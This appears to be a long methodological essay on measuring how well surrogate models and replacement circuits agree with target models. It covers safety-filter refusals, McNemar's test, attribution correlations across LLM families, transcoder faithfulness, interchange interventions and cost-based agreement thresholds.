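Accuracy can hide disagreement within a stratum, so reporting it by stratum isn't enough. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares small safety classifiers with the larger "teacher" models used to train them. It reports separate scores for clean, adversarial and harmless prompts, with confidence intervals, which is better than a single average. But it scores the models against correct labels rather than against each other.

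The smaller teacher raised false alarms on 11.5% of harmless prompts and one student did so on 10.3%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 1.2% to 21.8% of those prompts. Another student raised false alarms on only 3.8%, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 7.7%. This student may be the better filter, but it would poorly predict the teacher's false alarms.

### What to do with the disagreements

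After measuring agreement, testers can study the inputs where the surrogate and the model disagree to find out what the surrogate gets wrong. Before they do, they should set aside some inputs from each stratum so that they can test any pattern they find on cases that didn't suggest it.

#### Separate the two directions

The first step is to count how often each model refuses a request that the other answers. Suppose the 400 harmful requests in the example gave these results.

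| | Surrogate refuses | Surrogate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | 210 | 130 |
| Target answers | 30 | 30 |

In 130 cases, the surrogate makes the target look less cautious than it is. In another 30, the target answers a harmful request that the surrogate refuses. These 30 are more dangerous, because someone who searched for the target's failures by studying the surrogate would miss them. They make up half of the target's 60 failures and 7.5% of harmful requests, or about 375 a month.

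McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance such as 130 to 30 could easily be chance. If both models refused equally often in the long run, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. For two counts b and c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The value here is 100² ÷ 160, or 62.5, so the surrogate almost certainly refuses harmful requests less often than the target does.

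The formula is an approximation that works badly for small counts. The stratum of ordinary requests had only four disagreements. Even if all four went the same way, the result would not be significant, because four coin flips all land the same way 12.5% of the time. A significant result requires at least six disagreements, and with exactly six, all must go the same way.

A non-significant result on McNemar's test is not evidence of agreement, because the test only compares how often the two models refuse. If the 80 disagreements near the threshold split 42 to 38, the statistic is only 0.2, but the models still disagree on a fifth of requests. The test is therefore a form of aggregate matching, although it uses paired data. *High-volume workflow and performance comparisons for Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae testing* follows good practice by reporting positive and negative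 agreement alongside the test.

Testers should also run the test within each stratum. If the surrogate refuses too few harmful requests and too many requests in an unfamiliar language, the two imbalances could cancel in the pooled counts.

#### Run both models again

Some disagreements are only noise. *Comparison of BD MAX GBS and GenomEra GBS assays* ran two tests for a bacterium on 370 specimens and repeated both tests on the 20 specimens where the results differed. On the repeat, six specimens changed from positive to negative with the BD MAX test, and six changed from negative to positive with the GenomEra test. Much of the original disagreement came from tests that gave inconsistent results on the same specimen.

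The same can happen with chatbots whose output is partly random, so testers should run both models several more times on each request on which they disagreed and compare the refusal rates. With 20 runs, a rate near 50% is still uncertain by about 20 points either way, so requests with similar refusal rates may need more runs.

Testers should also rerun a random sample of the requests on which the models agreed. Suppose the target always refuses a request and the surrogate refuses it in 60% of runs. If each model is run once, they agree 60% of the time, so most requests like this would not show up as disagreements. If testers rerun only the disagreements, some will disappear by chance but no new ones can appear, which makes the surrogate look better than it is.

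#### Look for patterns

Next, testers group the stable disagreements by features such as topic, language or length. A language model can suggest patterns that a person might miss. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) shows a language model about 20 pairs of responses, each with one response from each of the two models being compared, and asks it to describe how they differ. It then tests that description statistically on responses to new prompts. This test is essential because a pattern found in only 20 pairs may be due to chance.

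*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does something similar with 1,000 prompts from real conversations and evaluates the results on another 500. Its descriptions take the form "Model A does X more than Model B", which can reveal a general tendency but only compares averages. Two models might mention safety equally often but in response to entirely different prompts, and a comparison of averages would miss that difference.

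*BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for groups of text on which one language model predicts the next words better than another. It found differences in formatting, specialised vocabulary and grammar that the models' average scores often hid, and the size of the gap between those averages did not indicate how many such groups existed. For circuits, researchers can group prompts by how the target model processes them. Rai and colleagues calculate how much each of the model's connections matters for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar results, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether each circuit also works on the other clusters.

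#### Describe where the models differ

If the inputs have readable features, testers can also fit a simple model that predicts where the target and surrogate will disagree. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*. The simplest approach is to label each input "same" or "different" and fit a decision tree to the labels. This tree can show where the two models differ, but not how the difference relates to how each one makes decisions.

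Haldar and colleagues fit a single decision tree to both models. The tree starts with shared questions and splits into a separate branch for each model where the same questions no longer suit both. Comparing the branches gives rules for where the models differ. In a breast cancer example, two models gave different predictions when one measurement was between 116.05 and 118.85 and another was below 0.1.

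Their experiments are further evidence against comparing accuracy alone. For each dataset, they chose the two models with the closest accuracies. In the eight datasets for which they give detailed results, those pairs still disagreed on 6% to 52% of inputs.

The joint tree gave an average of 21 rules per comparison, while fitting a separate tree to each model gave 337. But the joint tree found about 23% fewer of the real disagreements. The results varied widely between pairs of models.

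| Dataset and pair | Inputs on which the models disagree | Disagreements that the rules found | Predicted disagreements that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, largest accuracy gap | 20% | 88% | 96% |
| Income, smallest accuracy gap | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| Waveforms, smallest accuracy gap | 11% | 2% | 10% |

On the waveform data, the method did about as well as random guessing. So if it finds no useful rule, that is only weak evidence that the disagreements have no pattern. The oversampled strata should help because they contain more disagreements to learn from, but testers would need to weight the inputs before claiming that a rule covers a certain share of real traffic.

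A good rule describing where two models disagree can reveal something that no agreement rate would. Haldar and colleagues compared an advertising model before and after a change intended to make it fairer. The original already overestimated how many people who didn't own their homes would respond to an advertisement. The joint tree showed that the change made this worse for some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, because the new model predicted a response where the old one had not.

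Haldar and colleagues left language and images as an open problem, because individual tokens or pixels don't make readable rules. Testers can instead record features such as a prompt's language, topic and length, and fit the tree to those. The tree can then find only patterns that those features describe, so it works best alongside open-ended suggestions from a person or language model.

### Don't review only the disagreements

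Some medical researchers still use a form of discrepant resolution, a practice the FDA warns against. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers used a third test on specimens where two respiratory virus tests disagreed, then evaluated both original tests against the majority result.

The same procedure would inflate the surrogate's score in the worked example. Suppose testers run a third model on the 160 harmful requests where the target and surrogate disagree, and it matches each of them on half. The surrogate now agrees with the majority on 320 of the 400 requests (240 + 80). Its score rises from 60% to 80%, although neither the surrogate nor the target has changed.

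*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that specimens on which the tests disagreed were sent to a separate laboratory that didn't know the original results. It describes the laboratory's findings but does not use them to change the main agreement figures. Testers of surrogates can likewise report the original agreement and then explain the disagreements separately.

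When there are two possible outputs, reviewing only the disagreements is enough to show how much the target and surrogate differ in accuracy, but not how accurate either one is. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, and the cases where they agree don't affect that difference. Suppose experts review the 80 disagreements among the 400 inputs near the threshold and decide that the target was right in 50 and the surrogate in 30. The target is then 20 ÷ 400, or 5 percentage points, more accurate in that stratum.

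The review can't show how accurate either model is, because nobody has checked the 320 requests on which the models agreed. If both models were right on all of those, their accuracies would be 92.5% and 87.5%. If both were wrong on 60 of them, the figures would be 77.5% and 72.5%. In those 60 cases the surrogate would be reproducing the target's mistakes, which makes them among the most useful for studying how the target fails. Testers can estimate the number of shared errors by asking the experts to review a random sample of the agreements as well, without telling them which requests the models disagreed on.

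## Does agreement on outputs show that the explanation is right?

Agreement on outputs can't show that a surrogate's explanation is right, because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as Quicksort and Mergesort do. Agreement is still necessary, because the explanation can't apply unless the surrogate gives the same output as the target.

Researchers can learn more by changing the input to both models, or something inside them, and comparing the responses. Changing the input requires only the ability to query the models.

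### Do two models rely on the same sentences?

Chlenski and colleagues tested how well eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families could stand in for one another. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage.

They first compared the models' log-odds of answering "true", which they could calculate wherever an interface provided the probabilities of both answers. They left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of the study because those models' interfaces provide no probabilities.

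Next, they used leave-one-out attribution to measure how much each sentence mattered. They deleted one sentence from the prompt, ran the model again, and subtracted the new log-odds of "true" from the old. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "true" from 80% to 50%, the log-odds fall from about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20) to 0, so the sentence's attribution is 1.4. A negative attribution means that the sentence made "false" more likely. They did this for 27,516 sentences and a sample of 10,000 single words.

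Attributions are differences between a model's outputs, so two models with identical log-odds on every prompt, including the shortened ones, would also have identical attributions. But small gaps between the two models' outputs can produce large gaps between their attributions. Suppose deleting a sentence moves the target's log-odds from 5 to 4 and the surrogate's from 4.5 to 5. Both models answer "true" with and without the sentence, but the sentence supports that answer in the target and counts against it in the surrogate.

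The table gives median squared correlations. "Hosted" models are those that the researchers could reach only through an online service.

| Pairs of models | Predictions | Sentence attributions | Word attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Same family | 0.710 | 0.489 | 0.258 |
| Different families | 0.726 | 0.439 | 0.161 |
| Open surrogate, hosted target | 0.669 | 0.404 | 0.130 |

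The figures for sentence attributions ranged from 0.031 to 0.826 across the 55 pairs. The highest was for two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose predictions had a squared correlation of 0.956. In every pair, the sentence attributions matched less closely than the predictions did.

#### The gap mostly disappears within each answer

Much of the match in predictions comes from both models telling the "true" questions from the "false" ones, as with Llama and GPT-4o in the first section. Attributions aren't affected in the same way, because each compares a model's log-odds on two versions of the same question. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for the "true" questions and the "false" ones.

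| Questions | Predictions | Sentence attributions | Pairs whose predictions match better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly closes within each answer. It reverses on the questions that both models got right, but that result is hard to interpret because the log-odds on those questions all have the same sign. This narrower range lowers the correlation even if the models are just as close.

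The models' attributions differ a lot in this study, since even the highest median in the table leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. But the study doesn't show that models generally agree more on predictions than on attributions. Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing between surrogates, because pairs with better-matched predictions usually had better-matched attributions too, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

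#### The floor and the ceiling

Some agreement on attributions would arise even if neither model responded to a sentence's content. To estimate how much, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences that matched in role, position in the prompt, correct answer and each model's answer. The shuffled attributions still had a median squared correlation of 0.175 with the other model's.

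Nearly all of what remained after shuffling came from the sentence containing the question, because deleting the question tends to move any model away from the answer it gave. When the researchers used only sentences from the passage, the figure was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The passage-only figure is therefore a better measure of whether two models rely on the same evidence.

Noise in the models' outputs explains almost none of the disagreement between them. The researchers ran every model five times. The open models gave identical results each time, but GPT-4o's attributions had a correlation of 0.953 between runs and GPT-4.1's had 0.958. This noise limits the squared correlation between these two models to 0.953 × 0.958, or 0.913, the lowest limit for any pair. Dividing each pair's squared correlation by its limit raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455.

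Hosted models can also change over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same results in all five runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with results from the same service about two months earlier. Someone who validates a surrogate for a hosted model may need to repeat the test a few months later.

The results also leave out many of the prompts on which the hosted models were most confident. If a model is nearly certain of "true", the word "false" may not appear among the 19 words whose probabilities the service returns. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically excluded about a quarter of the sentences.

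### What a critic of correlation would ask

All these figures are squared correlations, so Bland and Altman's objections apply. Correlation ignores differences in scale, and the models' scales differ greatly. GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30, while Llama 3.1-8B's stay below 10.

Chlenski and colleagues chose the measure deliberately. A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, or vector, and its log-odds are a weighted sum of those numbers with fixed weights. Suppose a linear transformation turned the surrogate's vectors into the target's and matched up the weights as well. Then, for some constant c,

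target's log-odds ≈ c × surrogate's log-odds

The same would hold for attributions. The squared correlation would be close to 1 for any c, so a low squared correlation rules out this simple correspondence between the models.

This is a good reason to ignore scale, but squared correlation also ignores the sign of c and allows a constant offset, which the formula doesn't include. Because it ignores the sign, a surrogate that got the direction of every attribution wrong could still score 1. Reporting c and the unsquared correlation would rule this out.

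After rescaling with the best-fitting line, a squared correlation of 0.451 still leaves errors with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.451), or 74% of the standard deviation of the target's attributions. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 95% limits of agreement would be about ±1.45 of the target's standard deviations. A sentence with a predicted effect of 1 standard deviation could then have an actual effect anywhere from −0.45 to 2.45, so even its direction would be uncertain. For single words, the limits would be about ±1.79.

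Real attributions probably don't follow a bell curve, because many are close to zero. Researchers would need to plot the differences, and it would help to count how often the two models disagree about which answer a sentence favours.

### Attention patterns agree but explain little

Researchers who can see inside two models might compare their attention patterns instead. In two open models, these matched very well, with a median squared correlation of 0.904 between the models' average attention to each sentence.

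But attention was almost useless for predicting another model's attributions, with a median of 0.002. That comparison is a little unfair, because attributions can be negative and attention can't. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, the median rose to 0.20, or 0.14 for passage sentences alone. So attention gives some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer the sentence supports.

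They call this an "access–validity inversion" because the signals that require the most access to a model were less informative than deleting sentences. Some internal signals did better than attention, though. For passage sentences, how far a deletion moved the surrogate's final vector explained about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

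An auditor can't tell from a median over many prompts which individual explanations to trust. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked at prompts one by one for GPT-4o and its best open surrogate, Qwen 2.5-14B. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence, which they call its support.

| | Top third by support | Other two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Both models have the same most influential sentence | 82% | 47% |
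| Squared correlation of passage attributions | 0.57 | 0.14 |

In the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time, which means that much of Qwen's success doesn't require a language model. The pattern was similar for five other hosted targets and when Llama 3.1-8B was the surrogate.

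A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, and Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a substitute for support. Across the six targets, the most influential sentences matched in a median of 57% of the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% of the rest.

The method works mainly for questions whose answer is "true", because a single sentence in the passage often states the answer. An answer of "false" may depend on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting text can't reveal.

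A surrogate is a poor guide to the target's mistakes when it doesn't make them too. When a hosted target was wrong, its most influential sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts, depending on the target, if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen gave the right one. An auditor who wants to explain a mistake should first check that the surrogate makes it too.

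Anyone who can obtain GPT-4o's log-odds can also calculate its attributions without Qwen. The comparison is more useful as a check before studying Qwen's internals to learn about GPT-4o's.

#### Changing the instructions

In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues changed the models' instructions instead of deleting sentences. They used 400 problems that ask whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. When they replaced the standard instructions with ten alternatives, the mean squared correlation between models' log-odds rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the squared correlation between the changes in models' log-odds caused by the new instructions was only 0.092. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the squared correlation was 0.840 for the log-odds but only 0.095 for the changes.

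This resembles the test suggested earlier as an equivalent of trial-level validity, but compares changes on individual prompts instead of average changes. Some of the disagreement may be noise, especially where the instructions made little difference.

### Other evidence on borrowed explanations

Explanations of one model can still be useful for another. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) measured how accurately LIME explanations of one model predict another model's behaviour. On high-school computer science questions, explanations of Qwen 32B predicted that model's own behaviour with 88.9% accuracy. Explanations of the 7B version predicted the 32B model's behaviour with 81.3% accuracy, and explanations of the 0.5B version did so with 61.5% accuracy. Auditors might accept a loss of about eight points to save money, but much of the 61.5% accuracy may be due to chance.

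*AttriBoT* (2024) reports more encouraging results for leave-one-out attribution. It measures how deleting each part of the context changes the probability that a smaller model from the same family assigns to the target's response. These attributions were highly correlated with the target's own. However, the smaller model doesn't have to produce the response itself. A few decisive passages among many irrelevant ones could also raise the correlation, through the range effect described earlier.

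A surrogate may find good evidence for a model's outputs even if it rarely reproduces them. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) used small open models to find which earlier step explained an AI agent's action, such as the policy that allowed it to cancel a reservation. Across five models, those that reproduced the agent's actions more often did not always give better attributions. Two Granite models reproduced the actions much less often than a copy of the acting model did, but ranked the correct step higher.

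However, the correct source here came from human-checked annotations of the visible record. Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish the annotated source from what caused the action inside the model. A surrogate could find the policy that justifies a cancellation even if the agent ignored it.

### How a sparse replacement can take another route

Researchers train replacement models on the target's own internal activity, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a sparse model can reconstruct this activity accurately using a different algorithm from the target's.

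Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once.

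Training encourages the transcoder to memorise the answer because it penalises active features. The normal method needs three active features for the repeated list, while the memorised answer needs only one. The target had not memorised anything, so someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the target had memorised the answer.

Even if the transcoder's output matches the target's perfectly on the repeated list, a small change to the list would make their outputs differ. Suppose the memorised feature returns ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) for each of the first three numbers, and no other feature is active nearby. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.5, the target returns 0.5, 1, 1, while the transcoder returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

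The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the target's Jacobian and the transcoder's, and the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. In larger models, a transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable, because neurons that help represent several features add small effects that a simpler description should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

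#### Can a replacement skip steps?

Olah also explains that a transcoder can't differ too much from its target, because it has to predict each layer's output from that layer's real input. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, because their features can also write to later layers. Suppose a target takes four on/off switches as input and outputs "yes" if the first two differ and the last two differ. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder could instead have one early feature for each of the four settings whose correct output is "yes", and each feature could write the answer directly into the second layer's output. It could match the target on all 16 settings, but it would describe a lookup table instead of the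 target's two-step computation.

The training penalty can favour this shortcut, because letting an active feature write to one more layer usually adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in that later layer.

Someone who only wants to predict outputs can ignore the missing step if the surrogate matches its target on every possible input. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and a lookup table may fail on untested ones. Someone who wants to monitor or edit the intermediate result needs to know that it exists.

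Another reply is that lookup tables quickly become too large. With ten pairs of switches, the table would need 1,024 entries for the "yes" settings alone, while the two-step method would need only about 20 units in its first layer. A transcoder should therefore be less likely to use shortcuts for complicated tasks, although it could still use them for common phrases.

Skipping layers can also be correct. If several layers all strengthen the same feature, describing them as one step is simpler and still accurate. Researchers can check whether the target uses an intermediate step by stopping the second layer from receiving the first layer's result. If the target can no longer do the task, it was using that step.

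### Changing the same variable in both models

An interchange intervention tests an intermediate step more precisely. Researchers run a model on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then run it on the base again, replacing one intermediate result with its value from the source run.

In the switch example, the explanation claims that the target separately calculates whether the first two switches differ and whether the last two do. Researchers can choose two inputs that both lead to "no":

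| Run | First two differ? | Last two differ? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | Yes | No |
| Source | Yes | No | No |
| Base, with the first result from the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The explanation predicts that the swap will change the answer to "yes", even though neither input gives that answer on its own. Researchers then make the matching swap in the target by copying the internal activity that supposedly holds the first result. If the target also answers "yes", this supports the explanation. The lookup table has no separate first result to swap, so it makes no such prediction.

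Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the explanation and the target give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so per-example agreement on outputs is a special case of this measure.

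A variable often doesn't correspond to particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to variables spread across many neurons. The extended method learns a rotation of the network's activity that gives each variable its own set of coordinates, makes the swap in those coordinates, and rotates the result back.

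*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends applying these tests to replacement models, with the replacement's features as the variables. Researchers could also train replacements to pass the tests.

Intervening on the original model can test an explanation more strongly than matching outputs, as an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. Analysis of a replacement model suggested that Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. When researchers swapped the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this evidence is partly independent of the replacement model, because an unfaithful replacement would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

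#### What interventions leave open

A successful swap shows that a step affects the answer, but the model may also reach that answer in other ways. Several explanations can pass the same tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes three successive studies of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. The second study found the first explanation incomplete, and the third found both earlier explanations incomplete.

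The result also depends on how researchers locate a variable inside the target. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

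They also tested language models with random weights on the indirect-object task from the section on circuits. These models could not do the task, yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% with a flexible translation. Since the models had learned nothing, the translation must have supplied the missing computation.

Linear translations, such as rotations, tracked the models' real ability more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the models' own accuracy. The flexible translation also failed when the test used different names from the training examples. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how complex a translation they will allow, test it on new kinds of input, and run the same procedure on a random network. If the random network also passes, the result provides little evidence about the target.

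This problem is smaller for transcoders, because training fixes where each feature reads and writes before anyone runs the test. It is much harder to avoid when one language model stands in for another, because their internal activity has no built-in correspondence. If the target is closed, outsiders can compare how it and the surrogate respond to changes in the prompt, but they can't intervene inside the target to check whether it also contains a mechanism found in the surrogate.

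## How much agreement is enough, and when do averages suffice?

Bland notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. Testers therefore have to work out the consequences of each kind of disagreement.

### Setting a threshold from costs

The filter in the strata example answered 15% of the harmful requests that it should have refused. Suppose its developers collect 10,000 new harmful requests and want to find the roughly 1,500 that it answers, so they can fix these failures. Running the filter on a request and checking the result costs $2, or $20,000 for all of them. They could instead run a free surrogate on every request and check the filter only on the requests that the surrogate answers. Each failure they miss costs them an average of $100 later.

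The surrogate in that example answered 40% of harmful requests, including half of the target's failures. The developers would save $12,000 by checking only those 4,000 requests, but missing 750 failures would cost them $75,000. At $100 per missed failure, the saving covers at most 120, so a surrogate that answers 40% of harmful requests has to repeat at least 92% of the target's failures to break even.

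The table compares this surrogate with three others. The total cost includes both checks and missed failures.

| Surrogate | Target's failures that it repeats | Agreement | Kappa | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% | 0.07 | $83,000 |
| Answers 40% of requests, including every failure | 100% | 75% | 0.42 | $8,000 |
| Answers 10.5% of requests, all of them failures | 70% | 95.5% | 0.80 | $47,100 |
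| Refuses everything | 0% | 85% | 0 | $150,000 |

Only the second surrogate is cheaper than checking everything, although two of the others agree with the target more often. It raises many false alarms, but each costs $2, while a missed failure costs $100.

The original surrogate could be good enough if the costs were different. If a missed failure cost $12, using it would cost $17,000, compared with $20,000 for checking everything and $18,000 for checking nothing. Developers rarely know these costs precisely, but a rough range may be enough to decide. The original surrogate is cheaper than checking everything only if a missed failure costs less than $16, so anyone confident that the cost is higher can reject it.

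#### Tolerances for replacing human annotators

Researchers who want to replace human annotators with language models also have to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that the usual measures have no established cut-off. Their test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares, item by item, how well the model and that person match the remaining annotators. Because the model is cheaper, researchers using the test choose a tolerance that allows the model to do slightly worse. The model passes if, after this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators.

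*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to data in which different people label different items. The test draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the group's agreement falls. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the people's agreement score is 0.60, the mixed group has to score above 0.56, and if it is 0.90, above 0.89. Language models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each model used its best prompting technique. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because trying several techniques gave each model several chances to pass.

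Testers could adapt this to a surrogate by running a chatbot several times on each input and treating the runs as annotators. The default tolerance wouldn't work for a target that always gives the same output for a given input. The tolerance would be zero, and even a perfect copy would fail because the test requires a result strictly above zero. The 10% figure also comes from simulations, so it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be in any particular use.

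### Why verbal labels are a poor substitute

Many researchers instead interpret their kappa using the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four categories by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. The kappas, calculated from the published counts, are about 0.21 and 0.30. Both are in the scale's "fair" range, although the neurologists agreed on fewer than half of the patients.

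In the cost example, the developers would choose the wrong surrogate if they relied on the labels. They would pick the one with "substantial" agreement, which costs more than twice as much as checking everything, over the one worth using, which has only "moderate" agreement.

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, object to the labels for kappa values because they are subjective and don't account for uncertainty, and because researchers also apply them to other statistics. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* illustrates the first problem. An agreement level of 0.70 might be fine for measuring recreational runners' heart rates after a race. For a baby's heart rate during labour, the same level could lead doctors to treat some patients unnecessarily and fail to treat others.

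### Floors and ceilings

Even without an estimate of how much a surrogate's errors matter, testers can make its score easier to interpret by comparing it with the scores that a useless surrogate and a nearly ideal one would get. The next table does this for a filter that refuses 10% of requests.

| What the testers compare with the target's output | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A rule that answers every request | 90% |
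| An independent model with the surrogate's accuracy | 92% |
| The surrogate | 94% |
| The target's output on a reworded request | 95% |
| The target's output on a second run | 97% |

The surrogate's 94% agreement with the target is only two points above that of a model not built to imitate it. Those two points cover two-fifths of the distance from this floor to the ceiling, which is the target's agreement with itself. Testers should report all five figures alongside any such fraction, because the fraction becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together.

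The best way to measure the second floor is to use a real model, as in the independent-teacher control. If none is available, testers can calculate the agreement that independent errors would produce. That estimate will usually be too low, since unrelated models make some of the same mistakes.

To find the ceiling, testers run the target at least twice on each input, and they need to plan these repeats in advance. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of diseased arteries in which the expert who read one set of images could read each image only once. The study therefore couldn't show how much of the expert's disagreement with two other raters came from the expert's own inconsistency.

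Agreement between two runs is not a strict upper limit, as the earlier example of a surrogate that always refuses showed.

How often the target agrees with itself after a harmless rewording gives a useful second ceiling when people will make claims about the meaning of a request instead of its exact words. If the target often changes its decision after such a rewording, an explanation based only on meaning can't account for all its decisions. A surrogate that reproduces this sensitivity might exceed the ceiling, which would be a good sign if people also want to study how wording affects the target.

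#### A low score can be close to the ceiling

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, provide an example from data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's output. They used these estimates to predict how a large image classifier's outputs would change if they trained it on different subsets of the data. When the estimates came from the large classifier itself, the predictions had an average rank correlation of only about 0.21 with the actual results. Estimates from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller still reached about 0.19.

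Replacing the large classifier with a small one contributed very little to the low correlation of 0.19. Most of the shortfall came from the attribution method and from randomness in training, so a better method might reveal larger differences between small and large models.

Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, divides each network's error consistency with people by the error consistency between people, which serves as the ceiling. The ordinary network in the earlier experiment on images with conflicting shapes and textures reached about a fifth of that ceiling.

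Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, also give a concrete way to interpret the error consistency score. If a surrogate copies whether the target is right or wrong on some inputs, and otherwise makes errors independently at the same rate as the target, its error consistency equals the share of inputs on which it copies. A score of 0.5 then means it copies on half the inputs. Real surrogates needn't work this way, but the comparison is more informative than a label such as "moderate".

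If the accuracies differ, this interpretation holds only when the target is right on half of the inputs. If one model makes no mistakes and the other makes some, error consistency is always 0.

### How precise is the score?

In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 recordings, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the sample can't distinguish mediocre from excellent agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the 49 studies of such recordings in a recent review rarely reported confidence intervals.

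The bootstrap gives an approximate confidence interval for almost any agreement statistic. From 1,000 test inputs, testers draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They keep the target's and surrogate's outputs for each input paired and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this several thousand times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

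This assumes that the inputs are independent. The artery study had 2,625 measurements per rater, but they came from five vessels in three patients, and the student who ran it found that ordinary limits of agreement didn't apply. Similarly, ten rewordings of one request provide much less information than ten unrelated requests. Unless testers draw whole groups of related inputs in the bootstrap, the interval will usually be too narrow.

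#### Error consistency needs many inputs

Klein and colleagues found that estimates of error consistency are especially noisy. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in an influential earlier study. They recommend using at least 1,000 inputs and keeping accuracy around 75%, with a maximum of 90%.

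A standard large-sample formula shows why accuracy matters so much. The table gives approximate interval widths for two equally accurate models with an error consistency of 0.5.

| Accuracy of both models | Width with 400 inputs | Width with 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
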